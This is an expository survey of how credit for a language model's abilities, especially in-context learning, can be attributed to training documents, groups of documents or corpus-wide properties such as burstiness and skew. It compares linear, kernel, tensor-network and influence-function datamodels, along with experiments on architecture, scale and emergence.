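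When interactions are negligible, the choice of method hardly matters. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026) prove that a linear datamodel's scores approximately equal the influence-function slopes at the full training set if interactions are near zero, and otherwise differ from them by terms that depend on the interactions. In a simple classification problem with almost no interaction, the linear scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the true leave-one-out effects, and the slopes had a correlation of 0.97.

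One more number separates the two-document cases. The interaction between A and B is

v(both) − v(A only) − v(B only) + v(neither)

which is 1 for complements, −1 for substitutes and 0 for documents that don't interact. With more documents, an interaction index averages this quantity over the possible sets of other documents. The Banzhaf version weights those sets equally, and the Shapley version weights them by size. For two documents, the two Shapley values, the interaction and the outcome with neither document are enough to rebuild the whole table.

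The sign of an interaction can change during training. Heidari and colleagues split arithmetic exercises with five operators into two random halves. When the models were starting to learn such problems, the interaction between the halves was positive. By the end of training it was about −0.20, meaning the halves were redundant.

### Learning the whole table

If a developer sorts the training data into d groups and can include or leave out each one, there are 2^d possible training sets. The list of outcomes from all these sets corresponds to a norm of reaction in genetics. Two groups give 4 outcomes to measure, but 24 groups give 16.8 million, so researchers have to measure a sample and predict the rest.

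A tensor is a table with more than two dimensions, here one dimension per group with two positions, present and absent. A tensor network datamodel stores the table compactly. In one version, it is a sum of products:

v = Σᵣ Πⱼ (aᵣⱼ + bᵣⱼzⱼ)

Here zⱼ is 1 if group j is in the training set and 0 if it isn't, and the researchers fit a and b to the sets they have tried. Complements need one product, z₁z₂. Substitutes need two products, 1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂), because the ability is missing only when both documents are missing. Heidari and colleagues prove that if each test question requires some fixed combination of groups, the number of products never has to exceed the number of questions, however large the combinations are.

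Another version, the tensor train, goes through the groups in a fixed order and carries a few numbers from each group to the next. These numbers can record, for example, whether a required item has appeared yet.

Heidari and colleagues tested both on a task they designed to contain strong interactions. A small transformer has to follow a chain of additions, such as starting at 2, adding 4, then 7, then 3, and reaching 16. (The numbers wrap round after 30, like hours on a clock.) Symbols stand for the amounts to add, and the model can learn their meanings only from training examples. Each chain contains two symbols that depend on optional groups of training examples. Three groups teach each of those symbols with identical examples, so groups that teach the same symbol are substitutes, and groups that teach different symbols in a chain are complements.

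An all-or-nothing version of this ability involves interactions among six groups at once. A conventional formula with a term for every combination of up to six of the 24 groups would have 190,051 coefficients. The sum of products needs only four products, with 192 numbers in total.

They trained a new transformer on each of up to 1,024 random sets of groups, fitted several kinds of datamodel to the results, and used these to predict the outcomes for 256 other sets. The errors below are average squared errors divided by the variance of the outcomes, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average.

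| Datamodel | Error, 512 sets | Error, 1,024 sets |
|---|---|---|
| One score per group (linear) | 0.687 | 0.669 |
| Scores for groups and pairs | 0.467 | 0.348 |
| Scores for groups, pairs and triples | 0.510 | 0.342 |
| Kernel | 0.386 | 0.257 |
| Tensor network, sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| Tensor network, train | 0.188 | 0.071 |

The linear model captured about a third of the variance, while the tensor train captured 93 per cent. Doubling the number of sets barely helped the linear model, so it was limited by its form rather than a shortage of data. In the all-or-nothing version, with each group present half the time, additive effects account for exactly 40 per cent of the variance.

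The tensor models had some advantages that they wouldn't have on ordinary text. The task has just the structure that they represent efficiently. Heidari and colleagues also used their knowledge of which groups teach which symbol to propose an order for the tensor train, though they used held-out data to choose between that order and a shuffled one. The sum of products doesn't depend on the order, and it did nearly as well as the tensor train. A third, tree-structured tensor network had an error of 0.766, worse than the linear model's.

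Joint effects matter most when several groups are removed together. When Heidari and colleagues removed all three groups that teach one symbol, the linear model's typical error in predicting the damage was almost twice the tensor train's (2.74 against 1.40, in units of log probability). When only one group was removed, a baseline that used only the number of remaining groups did as well as the tensor train, presumably because two other groups still taught the same symbol.

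### What happens when the table becomes shares

The same experiments show how much information is lost when researchers reduce a good model of joint effects to one share per group. In a four-group example from Heidari and colleagues, an ability needs at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Every group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so the shares of any two groups add up to 1/2, but four of the six possible pairs produce the ability in full and the other two don't produce it at all.

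In a version of the chain task with eight groups, a kernel model's direct predictions of the loss had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual loss on new sets. Predictions made by adding up the same fitted model's Shapley values had a correlation of only 0.39.

Shares can also be a poor guide to choosing data. In a version with 12 groups, each chain needs three symbols and two groups teach each symbol. When the tensor train ranked sets of four groups by predicted performance, its top choice always covered every symbol. The three groups with the highest Shapley values from the same model covered every symbol only 40 per cent of the time, though choosing three is harder because no group can be redundant. Exact leave-one-out effects were zero for every group, so they gave no guidance.

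Modelling joint effects supports a limited kind of credit. Once researchers have fitted a table of joint effects, they can calculate Shapley values from it without training any more models. Anyone who distrusts the resulting shares can use the table to predict the effect of a particular removal. Predictions from the shares alone would be wrong for many removals.

### Results outside the designed task

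The gains are smaller when researchers have not built the interactions so deliberately. In the Sport–Music task, Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, on different selections from ten groups of documents, one for each half of five sport and music pairings. They used 88 of the 1,024 possible selections and measured how much of the variance each datamodel explained on selections not used to fit it. The linear model explained 0.579 of the variance, the sum of products 0.668, and an average of several tensor models 0.734.

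These figures varied by roughly 0.05 to 0.08 across 15 splits of the same results into fitting and test sets, so the ensemble's lead is stronger evidence than the single tensor model's, which is modest. It is unclear which interactions the tensor models captured, because adding terms for matched pairs of groups to the linear model did not help (0.556).

The results were mixed on AG News, a collection of news stories that models sort by topic. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on all 256 combinations of eight groups of training data, so they could compare each method's scores with exact Shapley values. Using 128 of these combinations, the tensor train's Shapley values had a median error of 0.33, compared with 0.36 for the linear model and 0.12 for a standard method that estimates Shapley values directly. When they combined results across different numbers of observed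 combinations, the kernel model and models limited to low-order interactions did better than the tensor networks.

The kernel datamodel of Zhang, Duan and Zhang is simpler and assumes that similar training sets give similar results. It predicts the result for a new set from the sets already tried, and each one's contribution shrinks exponentially with the number of items on which it differs from the new set. To avoid training a model for every set, the researchers estimate the results from the gradients of one starting model, with an average error of 0.4 to 2.4 per cent in their tests.

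The paper reports that kernel models' correlation with the true effects is about 25 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of earlier methods. For examples in a prompt about coin flips, for instance, the rank correlation rose from 0.43 with a linear model to 0.54 with the kernel. On a set of robot-control tasks, where the linear model already did well, it rose from 0.76 to 0.80. The method gives credit to training tasks and to examples in prompts, and the paper doesn't test it on pretraining documents.

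### Adding pairs to influence functions

Influence functions can also take account of joint effects without a sample of retrained models. Heo and colleagues keep the usual sum of slopes and add a term for each pair of examples:

effect of removing a group ≈ sum of slopes + ½ Σ κ(i, j)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs in the group, including each example with itself. Removing an example shifts the model's weights, and κ(i, j) measures how much the shifts from i and j reinforce each other, given how the behaviour curves as the weights move. Suppose a model is at the minimum of its loss, and moving x steps away raises the loss by x²/2. Removing either of two near-identical examples moves the model one step and raises the loss by 1/2. Removing both moves it two steps and raises the loss by 2, twice the sum of the separate effects. The standard influence function predicts no change in either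 case because the slope at the minimum is zero, but the added terms give the correct increases.

For simple classifiers, Heo and colleagues prove that two similar examples tend to be redundant if they have the same label and complementary if their labels differ. For example, two nearly identical photographs of cats give the classifier mostly the same information, while photographs of a cat and a dog that look alike help it tell the two animals apart.

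They then returned to the groups of similar examples on which the standard method had often failed. On all six combinations of dataset and model, the new estimates had the highest rank correlation with actual retraining, up to 0.67 higher than the standard method's. They also used the method to choose about 13,500 of 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. This selection did best on five of seven tests and averaged 66.9, compared with 63.0 for random choice and 57.3 for choosing the examples with the highest individual influence. Choosing by individual influence probably did worse than random choice because the highest-scoring examples tend to resemble one another.

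Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a whole set of examples by how much more uncertain a prediction would become without it, instead of adding up individual scores. A second copy of an example removes little uncertainty beyond what the first removed, so the method doesn't count the same credit several times for a set of near-duplicates.

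Pairwise terms still miss interactions among three or more documents. If any one of three documents is enough for a model to learn an ability, removing one or two of them from the full corpus changes nothing. All individual and pairwise effects are then zero, yet removing all three documents destroys the ability. A fact that appears on thousands of web pages is a much more extreme case.

### Searching for interactions among single examples

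Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, look for interactions among individual training images instead of groups of images. They reuse the 300,000 networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each of 60 test images, they fit decision trees that predict a network's margin on that image, given which training images the network saw. A tree can represent a rule such as "if this frog is in and that bird is out". An algorithm then turns the trees into a list of interactions.

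The redundant combinations were mostly images that closely resembled each other and the test image. The synergistic ones often contained images from different classes, which together seemed to mark the boundary between those classes. This fits what Heo and colleagues proved about labels. However, the evidence is mainly pictures of the strongest combinations, and Butler and colleagues don't report how accurately the method predicts the results of new training runs. They also acknowledge that their definition of synergy is a heuristic. For one frog image, it counted redundant bird images as synergistic.

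ProxySPEX's main results come from a different use, in which Butler and colleagues hide parts of a model's input and measure how its output changes. ProxySPEX reproduced the output about 20 per cent more faithfully than methods with one score per part, and it needed about a tenth as many runs of the model as its predecessor. It saves runs by assuming that an important combination of three words usually contains important pairs and single words, a pattern that they found in language models. Nobody knows whether training documents follow the same pattern. Documents A and B, with their contradictory conventions, would not follow it, because neither has any effect on average and all of the variance comes from the pair.

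### The cost of more documents

Each additional document doubles the number of possible training sets, so 300 documents give more sets than there are atoms in the observable universe. Even considering only pairs is impractical for a large corpus, because a million documents form about 500 billion pairs. The 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 form 1.25 billion pairs, and Butler and colleagues had 300,000 networks from which to learn about them.

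Tensor networks and kernels avoid this growth only if the table has a simple structure. Heidari and colleagues needed to try just 0.006 per cent of the possible sets on the 24-group task, but they had designed the task to have a simple structure. In another test, they drew the four examples for each prompt from a pool of 500 and fitted datamodels to 800 such prompts. The best joint-effects models reduced the typical error of the linear model by only 7 to 10 per cent. Even this test involved no retraining, because the language model's weights stayed fixed.

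This line of work has therefore succeeded with a few dozen groups at most, small models, or a round of fine-tuning. None of these experiments measures the joint effects of individual pretraining documents on in-context learning or any other ability.

Sorting documents into groups makes the number of training runs manageable, but it creates two other problems. A datamodel of this kind represents each group only as present or absent, so it can't predict the effect of a new group without more training runs, just as a grower's table of named soils can't predict the effect of a soil it doesn't list. And a developer who finds that a group of a million web pages deserves a quarter of the credit for an ability still has to divide that quarter among the pages.

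## The case for crediting the corpus as a whole

Dividing credit among a million web pages may be pointless if almost any million pages of the same kind would have done as well. Chan and colleagues defend a view of this sort for in-context learning, holding that a transformer acquires the ability when its training data has certain statistical features, such as items that come in clusters and many rarely seen classes. Language has these features whichever documents a developer collects.

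### Handwritten characters with fixed labels

Chan and colleagues tested this with images instead of text so that they could control the data. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence contains eight images, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the model has to predict.

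Each character normally keeps the same label throughout training. In a bursty sequence, the query's character appears three times among the eight labelled images. A second character also appears three times, so the model can't succeed by repeating the most common label. In a non-bursty sequence, the images are a random draw from the whole collection.

A model can therefore solve a bursty sequence either by memorizing which label goes with which character or by looking back and copying the label from the context. Both strategies give the right answer, and nothing in the task forces the model to prefer one. Chan and colleagues used two tests to find out which strategy a trained model relied on:

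- The in-context test uses two characters that never appeared in training. The context has four images of each, and the researchers assign the labels 0 and 1 to the two characters at random, so only the context can give the answer. Guessing scores 50 per cent.
- The in-weights test uses characters from training with their usual labels, but the query's character is missing from the context. Only memory can give the answer, and guessing is usually right once in 1,600 tries.

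Their standard model was a small transformer with 12 layers and about 830,000 weights. They trained it for 500,000 steps and repeated most conditions three or five times.

| Change to the training data | In-context learning | In-weights learning |
|---|---|---|
| More of the sequences are bursty | Rises | Falls |
| More characters: from 100 to 1,600, then to 12,800 | Rises | Falls |
| More variety in each character: one fixed image, then noisy copies, then 20 people's drawings | Tends to rise | Falls |
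| Several possible labels for each character | Rises | Not reported |
| More skew in how common the characters are | Falls | Rises for the commonest characters, up to a point |

The number of characters affected in-context learning even when 90 per cent of sequences were bursty, and Chan and colleagues conclude that in-context learning needs both burstiness and many classes. They reached 12,800 characters by rotating and flipping the originals. Some characters look the same after a flip, so this step also gave some images more than one label, which promotes in-context learning on its own.

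Twenty people's versions of a character are harder to recognize than one fixed image, but the researchers were surprised to find that this variety hindered memorizing more than copying from the context.

In most of these experiments, models got worse at one kind of learning as they got better at the other. Large language models can do both, and Chan and colleagues got a model to do both by making some characters more common than others. They set the frequency of the character ranked x in proportion to 1/x^α, so a larger exponent α gives a more skewed distribution. They used 12,800 characters. With an exponent of 0, all characters are equally common, and the model learned in context but memorized almost nothing. With an exponent of 1, the ten most common characters make up 29 per cent of the data, and the model did well on both tests. With an exponent of 2, those ten make up 94 per cent, and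 the model showed little in-context learning. Word frequencies in many natural languages have an exponent of about 1.

That last result is a little weaker than it looks, because the in-context test compares only the model's scores for the labels 0 and 1. When Chan and colleagues let the model choose among all the labels, an exponent of 1 was still the only one that gave both abilities, but the model did relatively poorly on the in-context test.

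The burstiness experiment is the best evidence for crediting the corpus as a whole. Making random sequences bursty changes only which images appear together, leaving the images, their labels and the average frequency of each character the same. The characters in the in-context test were also new, so no particular training image could have supplied the answers.

### Tests beyond handwriting

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting In-Context Learning in Vision-Language Models for Videos*, tested the same properties in models that describe videos. Each training item had 16 clips with descriptions, followed by a query clip. To create burstiness, they chose clips so that half shared the query's verb and half shared its noun, but none shared both. A clip of somebody cutting a carrot might follow other clips of cutting and other clips of carrots. They then removed burstiness, skew and variety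 of wording, one at a time, and found that each contributed to in-context learning, though to different degrees. They reduced the skew by training on only the 100 or 500 most common actions, which also reduced the number of classes, so this experiment can't separate the two effects. They also built their models around existing language models, already trained on text, so the result is more about extending in-context learning to video than creating it.

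Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, used a setup closer to ordinary language modelling. They split burstiness into frequency, which is how often a text returns to a token A after an earlier A B, and reliability, which is how often B then follows again. They generated text with 60 combinations of the two, using word-pair statistics from real web pages, and trained a two-layer transformer on each.

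Induction heads formed only if frequency and reliability were both high enough, and reliability mattered more. If frequency is 10 per cent and reliability 90 per cent, 9 per cent of tokens complete a repeated pair, and the same is true if the two values are swapped. Induction heads formed in the first case but not in the second, where a copying rule would be wrong 90 per cent of the time and so of little use to the model.

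Aoyama and colleagues then varied the skew of the token distribution, whether tokens fell into categories that behave alike, and whether each token affected which one came next. Three of their nine token distributions drew each token independently of the one before. By their main measure, these three produced no induction heads, even with frequency and reliability both at 90 per cent. The other six, in which each token did affect the next, gave these results:

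| Frequency and reliability of repeated pairs | Zipf-like skew and categories | Other combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | No induction heads | No induction heads |
| 10% and 30% | Induction heads | No induction heads |
| 90% and 90% | Induction heads | Induction heads |

Skew therefore makes a difference only near the boundary, where there is barely enough repetition. Properties of a corpus interact just as documents do, which complicates the idea that each property has its own share of the credit. The experiment measures induction heads, but Aoyama and colleagues note that other researchers attribute few-shot learning to a different kind of attention head.

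Repetition may help by bringing matching items closer together. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that longer contexts delay the emergence of induction heads, and suggests that burstiness effectively shortens the context.

Two papers qualify the list of helpful properties. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, compared two datasets of 256,000 labelled images, one with 12,800 characters and 20 images of each, the other with 1,600 characters and 160 images of each. The first produced stronger in-context learning, so variety within a class helps only up to a point. They also found that the ability often fades when training continues well past Chan and colleagues' 500,000 steps. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, derive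 a trade-off for heavy-tailed data, in which extreme cases are relatively common. Such data helps a model identify the task a prompt sets when conditions change, but it harms generalization, especially when data is scarce.

### Why the mixture matters

There is also a theoretical argument that in-context performance depends on the whole corpus. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, start from the loss that language models minimize, summed over positions in the text. If a model predicts as well as possible, its average loss at each position equals the uncertainty that remains given the preceding tokens. In text whose statistics don't drift with position, more context can't increase that uncertainty and usually reduces it, so a well-trained model will predict better as it reads further.

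How a model uses its context depends on the mixture of sources in its training data. Suppose a corpus consists of records of coin tosses. Half the documents come from a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and half from a coin that lands heads 10 per cent of the time. After one tail, the second coin is probably in use, and an ideal model gives heads a probability of 18 per cent on the next toss. If the second coin had supplied only 1 per cent of the documents, the model would give heads a probability of 83 per cent after the same tail. The two corpora differ only in their proportions of the two kinds of document, which are a property of the whole corpus and not of any single document.

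This argument covers patterns that occur in the training data. Riechers and colleagues leave aside new kinds of task, so the argument does not fully explain how a model can sort film reviews into "foo" and "bar".

### The same data in a different network

Chan and colleagues also kept the data fixed and replaced the transformer with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a fixed-size summary forward. They tried a plain recurrent network and an LSTM, which is designed to remember for longer. The data had 1,600 characters, and 90 per cent of the sequences were bursty. They trained each of the three architectures 15 times at each of two depths, with different learning-rate settings, for a total of 90 runs. Only transformers learned in context. The recurrent networks never did better than chance at this, and they were no better than transformers at memorizing,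 so a preference for memorizing doesn't explain the failure.

Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, repeated the burstiness experiment with 13 architectures and 1,512 training runs. None of the architectures learned in context from non-bursty sequences alone. Together the two studies suggest this simplified table, where 1 means that the model learns in context:

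| | Non-bursty data | Bursty data with many characters |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0 | 0 |
| Transformer | 0 | 1 |

This is an interaction of the kind that Lewontin described, since the effect of the data depends on the architecture and the effect of the architecture depends on the data. An analysis of variance would still produce shares, and they would depend on which training runs someone chose to include:

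| Runs with a transformer | Runs with bursty data | Data | Architecture | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 50% | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| 50% | 90% | 9% | 82% | 9% |

There is no general answer to how much of in-context learning is due to data and how much to architecture. In a survey of laboratories that nearly all use transformers, the credit would go to the data, while in a survey of laboratories that use similar text but different architectures, it would go to the architecture. The Shapley value gives each half the credit, but if we count burstiness and the number of characters as separate causes, and in-context learning needs both, the data's share rises to two-thirds.

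Switching a transformer's training data from non-bursty to bursty gives it the ability. When the data is already bursty, switching from a recurrent network to a transformer has the same effect.

Even these statements need a comparison set, because Lee and colleagues' results contradict one cell of the table. On bursty data, all three of their recurrent networks learned in context in their best runs. When every sequence was bursty, the best run of a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM, scored about 87 per cent after 70,000 steps. The best LSTM scored 71 per cent and the best plain recurrent network 60, compared with 95 for a transformer modelled on GPT-2. On average the recurrent networks still failed, and Lee and colleagues attribute the successes to lucky settings. The effect of architecture therefore depends on whether we compare typical runs or the best ones.

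Transformers also differ from one another. When half the sequences were bursty, a transformer modelled on Llama 2 strongly favoured in-context learning and one modelled on GPT-2 did not. Lee and colleagues suspect the difference comes from how each design represents token positions.

An interaction can also change the size of an effect without switching it on or off. In *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied models that have to infer a hidden linear rule from the examples in a prompt. They compared softmax attention, the standard method by which a transformer weighs earlier tokens, with linear attention, a simpler version. When the examples resemble one another but the query is independent of them, the prompt is equivalent to one with fewer, independent examples. With no noise and a correlation measure of 3 (independent examples have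 a measure of 1), 30 examples are equivalent to only 10. When the query also resembles the examples, error falls modestly with linear attention and much more with softmax attention, so the benefit of clustering in the data depends on the model's design.

### One example among billions

Some researchers doubt that the effect of a single example on a large model is even well defined. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) points out that removing one example from a training set of billions leaves it almost identical, so the model's weights and outputs are unlikely to change by a statistically significant amount. Many training methods are also meant to be insensitive to single examples. Stable algorithms change little when one example is removed, a property linked to how well they generalize. Differentially private algorithms limit what anyone can infer about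 whether a particular person's data was included. Ley and colleagues argue that the leave-one-out effect may be "ill-defined" for such algorithms.

The problem appears even in tiny datasets. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) trained small image classifiers with and without each training image, and varied the starting weights. With a training set of 500 photographs, the average p-value for the effect of one image on one test prediction was 0.69. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the image had no effect.) So the effect was usually too small to distinguish from noise. But some pairs of training and test images showed a consistent effect, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution scores only for such pairs.

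These results show that single-example effects are hard to measure, not that they are undefined. Ley and colleagues themselves define the leave-one-out effect as a difference between two averages over many training runs. These averages exist even when their difference is too small to detect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues similarly define an example's influence as the change it causes in the distribution of models that training can produce. Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix all the randomness and ask about one particular model. Their question has an exact answer, though part of it may be due to the random seed.

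Detecting a small effect can still take an impractical number of training runs. Random seeds alone give image classifiers' accuracy a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points, so detecting an effect of 0.01 points at two standard errors would take about 2,000 runs with the example and 2,000 without it. An effect of 0.0001 points would take about 20 million of each. Influence functions avoid this by calculating a slope instead of retraining. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, scored 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion weights. They tested such scores on a smaller model by adding them up for subsets of the data and retraining, which can confirm scores only in groups.

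To solve this, Ley and colleagues measure the leave-one-out effect of whole groups. Besides the baseline runs on the full corpus, this takes one set of training runs per group instead of one per example. A group can have a large effect even if each member's is minute. Differential privacy is consistent with this, since it limits the effect of any one example, and the limit for a group loosens as the group grows.

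But grouping documents helps only if the groups are well chosen. A random tenth of a large corpus is about as bursty and skewed as the rest, so removing it leaves both properties almost unchanged. If in-context learning depends on those properties, any random tenth will score close to zero. To find an effect, a developer would have to group documents by the property itself, for instance by removing every document in which rare names recur.

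### What one document can have

Burstiness is partly a property of individual documents. A novel that repeats its heroine's name 400 times is repetitive whatever else is in the corpus, and a model could learn copying from it. But burstiness also requires that the name be rare elsewhere, which depends on the other documents. In Chan and colleagues' data, each sequence was either bursty or not, and the burstiness of the dataset was the fraction of sequences that were bursty.

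A skewed class distribution is a property of the whole corpus. Suppose a corpus has nine documents about cats and one about dogs, and each mentions only its own animal. The corpus is skewed towards cats, but no single document is skewed in this sense, because each contains just one class. Data can also be bursty without being skewed, as in Chan and colleagues' first experiments, which used bursty sequences in which all the characters were equally common overall.

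Defenders of document credit can object that a corpus property only summarizes the documents in the corpus. The only way to change the proportion of bursty documents is to add, remove or alter documents. On this view, crediting the corpus for its burstiness just means crediting the bursty documents together.

The objection is largely right for burstiness. Suppose the ability depends only on the fraction of documents that are bursty, and that 900,000 of a million are. Adding a bursty document raises the fraction by about 0.1 millionths, and adding a non-bursty one lowers it by about 0.9 millionths. A document's score is this change multiplied by how steeply the ability rises with the fraction. So every bursty document gets the same small positive score, whatever it is about, and every non-bursty document gets a negative score nine times as large.

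These scores add up to zero, because 900,000 × 0.1 equals 100,000 × 0.9. The same is true of any mixture, since duplicating the whole corpus leaves the fraction unchanged. A developer can use the slopes to decide which kind of document to add, but they can't be shares of an ability that depends on a proportion. Shapley values would add up to the full gain, and they too would give all the bursty documents equal credit.

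Credit for skew is harder to assign to individual documents. Adding another document about dogs reduces the skew in the corpus with nine documents about cats and one about dogs, but increases it in a corpus with nine about dogs and one about cats. The documents jointly determine the skew, as the objection says, but none of them has a fixed effect on it. And since in-context learning coexisted with memorizing only at a moderate skew, even whether a developer should want more skew or less depends on the rest of the corpus.

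The objection also leaves out how documents are arranged. Two corpora can contain the same documents but differ in which ones a model sees together, so a developer can make training sequences more bursty by repacking documents without adding any. But documents can also matter in ways that a few corpus statistics don't capture, as when particular samples speed up the formation of induction heads. A measure such as the fraction of bursty documents treats all the documents in each category as interchangeable, an assumption that experiments can test.

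## How scale, alternatives and timing change the answer

Researchers who score each document separately and researchers who model joint effects disagree first about what an interaction is. It may reflect how networks learn, or it may come from the unit researchers chose for the outcome and the training sets they compared, in which case a better choice would remove it. There are clear cases of both.

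### Probability and log-odds

Saunshi and colleagues consider a model that answers a question correctly only if it has seen enough related examples. Suppose 20 training examples are related to the question and the model needs more than half of them. Each is in the training set with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. A single example makes a difference only if exactly 10 of the other 19 are present, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. For ten examples, these effects add up to about 0.03 percentage points. But removing those ten together leaves at most ten, which is too few, so the chance of a correct answer falls from almost 100 per cent to zero. The group's effect is about 3,100 times the sum of its members' effects. With 40 related examples and a group of 20, it is about 60 million times the sum. Saunshi and colleagues prove that the gap in examples like this can grow exponentially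 with the size of the group.

In a smoother version of the example, the probability of a correct answer rises gradually as related examples join the training set. We can also measure this outcome in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct answer divided by the probability of all the wrong ones. A probability of 50 per cent has log-odds of 0, and 99 per cent has log-odds of about 4.6. Suppose the log-odds are −10 with none of the 20 related examples, and each example adds 1:

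| Related examples present | Log-odds | Probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 19 | 9 | 99.988% |
| 15 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 0 | −10 | 0.005% |

Removing one of the 20 examples lowers the probability by 0.008 percentage points. Removing ten lowers it by 50 points, more than 600 times the summed effects of ten single removals. Removing one example lowers the log-odds by 1, and removing ten lowers them by 10.

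The effects add exactly in log-odds because Saunshi and colleagues built the example that way, and real networks need not behave like it. Some evidence suggests that image classifiers come close. Ilyas and colleagues fitted their linear datamodels to a network's margin, which is nearly its log-odds, and Saunshi and colleagues think this may help explain why the effects of groups of images were close to additive. In those experiments, the effect of deleting images grew in proportion to the number deleted, or more slowly.

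A change of scale can create or remove an interaction. Suppose a model's log-odds are −10 with neither of two documents, −4 with only one, and 2 with both. Each document adds 6 whether or not the other is present. The corresponding probabilities are 0.005 per cent, 1.8 per cent and 88 per cent, so on the probability scale the documents look like near-perfect complements.

Some interactions remain under any change of scale. If a model gains an ability only when it trains on both of two documents, the outcome is 0 with neither document, 0 with either one alone, and 1 with both. On any scale that distinguishes 0 from 1, each document has an effect only when the other is present. Rescaling can't remove the interaction between Lewontin's crossing genotypes either, because each genotype still does better than the other in one environment and worse in the other.

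The right scale depends on why someone is asking. A company that sells correct answers should care about probability, just as Wahlsten's grower, who sells plants by the centimetre, should care about centimetres. A researcher studying how training builds an ability has a reason to prefer log-odds, because training works by reducing the loss on each token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. When that probability is small, the log-odds almost equal the loss with its sign reversed. Dividing revenue among authors is difficult because revenue is more likely to follow correct answers than log-odds, and in these examples the effects on correct answers don't add up well.

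### Abilities that appear suddenly

The choice of scale is also central to a dispute about emergent abilities, which seem to appear abruptly as models grow. Barez and colleagues trace the dispute to a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues that reported such abilities and a 2023 reply by Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued that they are artefacts of the metric. If a ten-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets 11 per cent of answers right. At 90 per cent per token it gets 35 per cent of answers right, and at 99 per cent it gets 90 per cent right. Steady improvement on tokens therefore looks like a sudden jump in correct answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes this general mechanism, in which a benchmark measures how often a continuous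 score passes a threshold. It treats a claim of emergence as stronger if the jump persists when researchers change the metric or the prompt.

If the metric explained every jump, many interactions between documents might also be artefacts, because a document that seems useless alone might be improving the model by too little to cross the threshold. Barez and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that the metric explains some reported cases but not others. Researchers have found sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. It is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in the underlying mechanism.

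A smooth metric can mislead too. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue that breakthroughs happen often during training, but that averaging the loss over all the data hides them. They group examples whose losses change in similar ways over training and find clusters that correspond to interpretable breakthroughs in arithmetic and English. Conversely, Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads, the parts of a transformer that look back at earlier tokens, gradually become induction heads. Their contributions are largely additive, but together they produce a sharp change in the model's behaviour.

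### How often each document is present

Even after choosing a scale, we need to decide which other training sets to compare with the actual one. Take two documents that are both needed for an ability, and include each independently with probability p. The outcome is 1 with probability p² and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p²(1 − p²). A document's linear score is its average effect, which is p because it helps only if the other is present. Since the presence of a document has variance p(1 − p), a score of p accounts for p² × p(1 − p) of the variance in the outcome, and two such scores account for 2p³(1 − p). Dividing by the total gives

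additive share = 2p³(1 − p) / [p²(1 − p²)] = 2p / (1 + p)

If either document is enough on its own, each matters only when the other is absent. We can therefore replace p with 1 − p, which gives 2(1 − p) / (2 − p).

| Probability of including each document | Additive share if both are needed | Additive share if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 18% |

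An additive share of 95 per cent can thus come from complements that are usually present or from substitutes that are usually absent.

The choice of p matters more when an ability needs more documents. If it needs k of them, the same calculation gives an additive share of kp^(k−1)(1 − p) / (1 − p^k). For ten documents, this is 1 per cent at p = 0.5, 59 per cent at p = 0.9 and 96 per cent at p = 0.99. A researcher would therefore find almost pure interaction by training on random halves of the data, but almost none by removing 1 per cent at a time.

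Ilyas and colleagues found that the best value of p depends on the purpose. In their example of a typical photograph of a plane against a blue sky, if p is close to 1, every training set contains plenty of similar photographs. The network therefore always does well, and no single training photograph gets much weight, even if their total effect is large. With a smaller p, some training sets contain none of the similar photographs, and the regression divides the group's effect among its members. An unusual photograph whose classification depends on just a few training images needs a large p, because a small p spreads the credit over too many images.

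Random halves are popular partly because they make the most efficient use of each trained model. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Feldman and Zhang showing this, and also showing that larger subsets give a more accurate estimate of an example's effect in the full training set. The choice may not always matter much. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced a way to calculate attribution scores with less computation, reports that scores from random halves still predicted behaviour well at other subset sizes, though the correlations fell somewhat.

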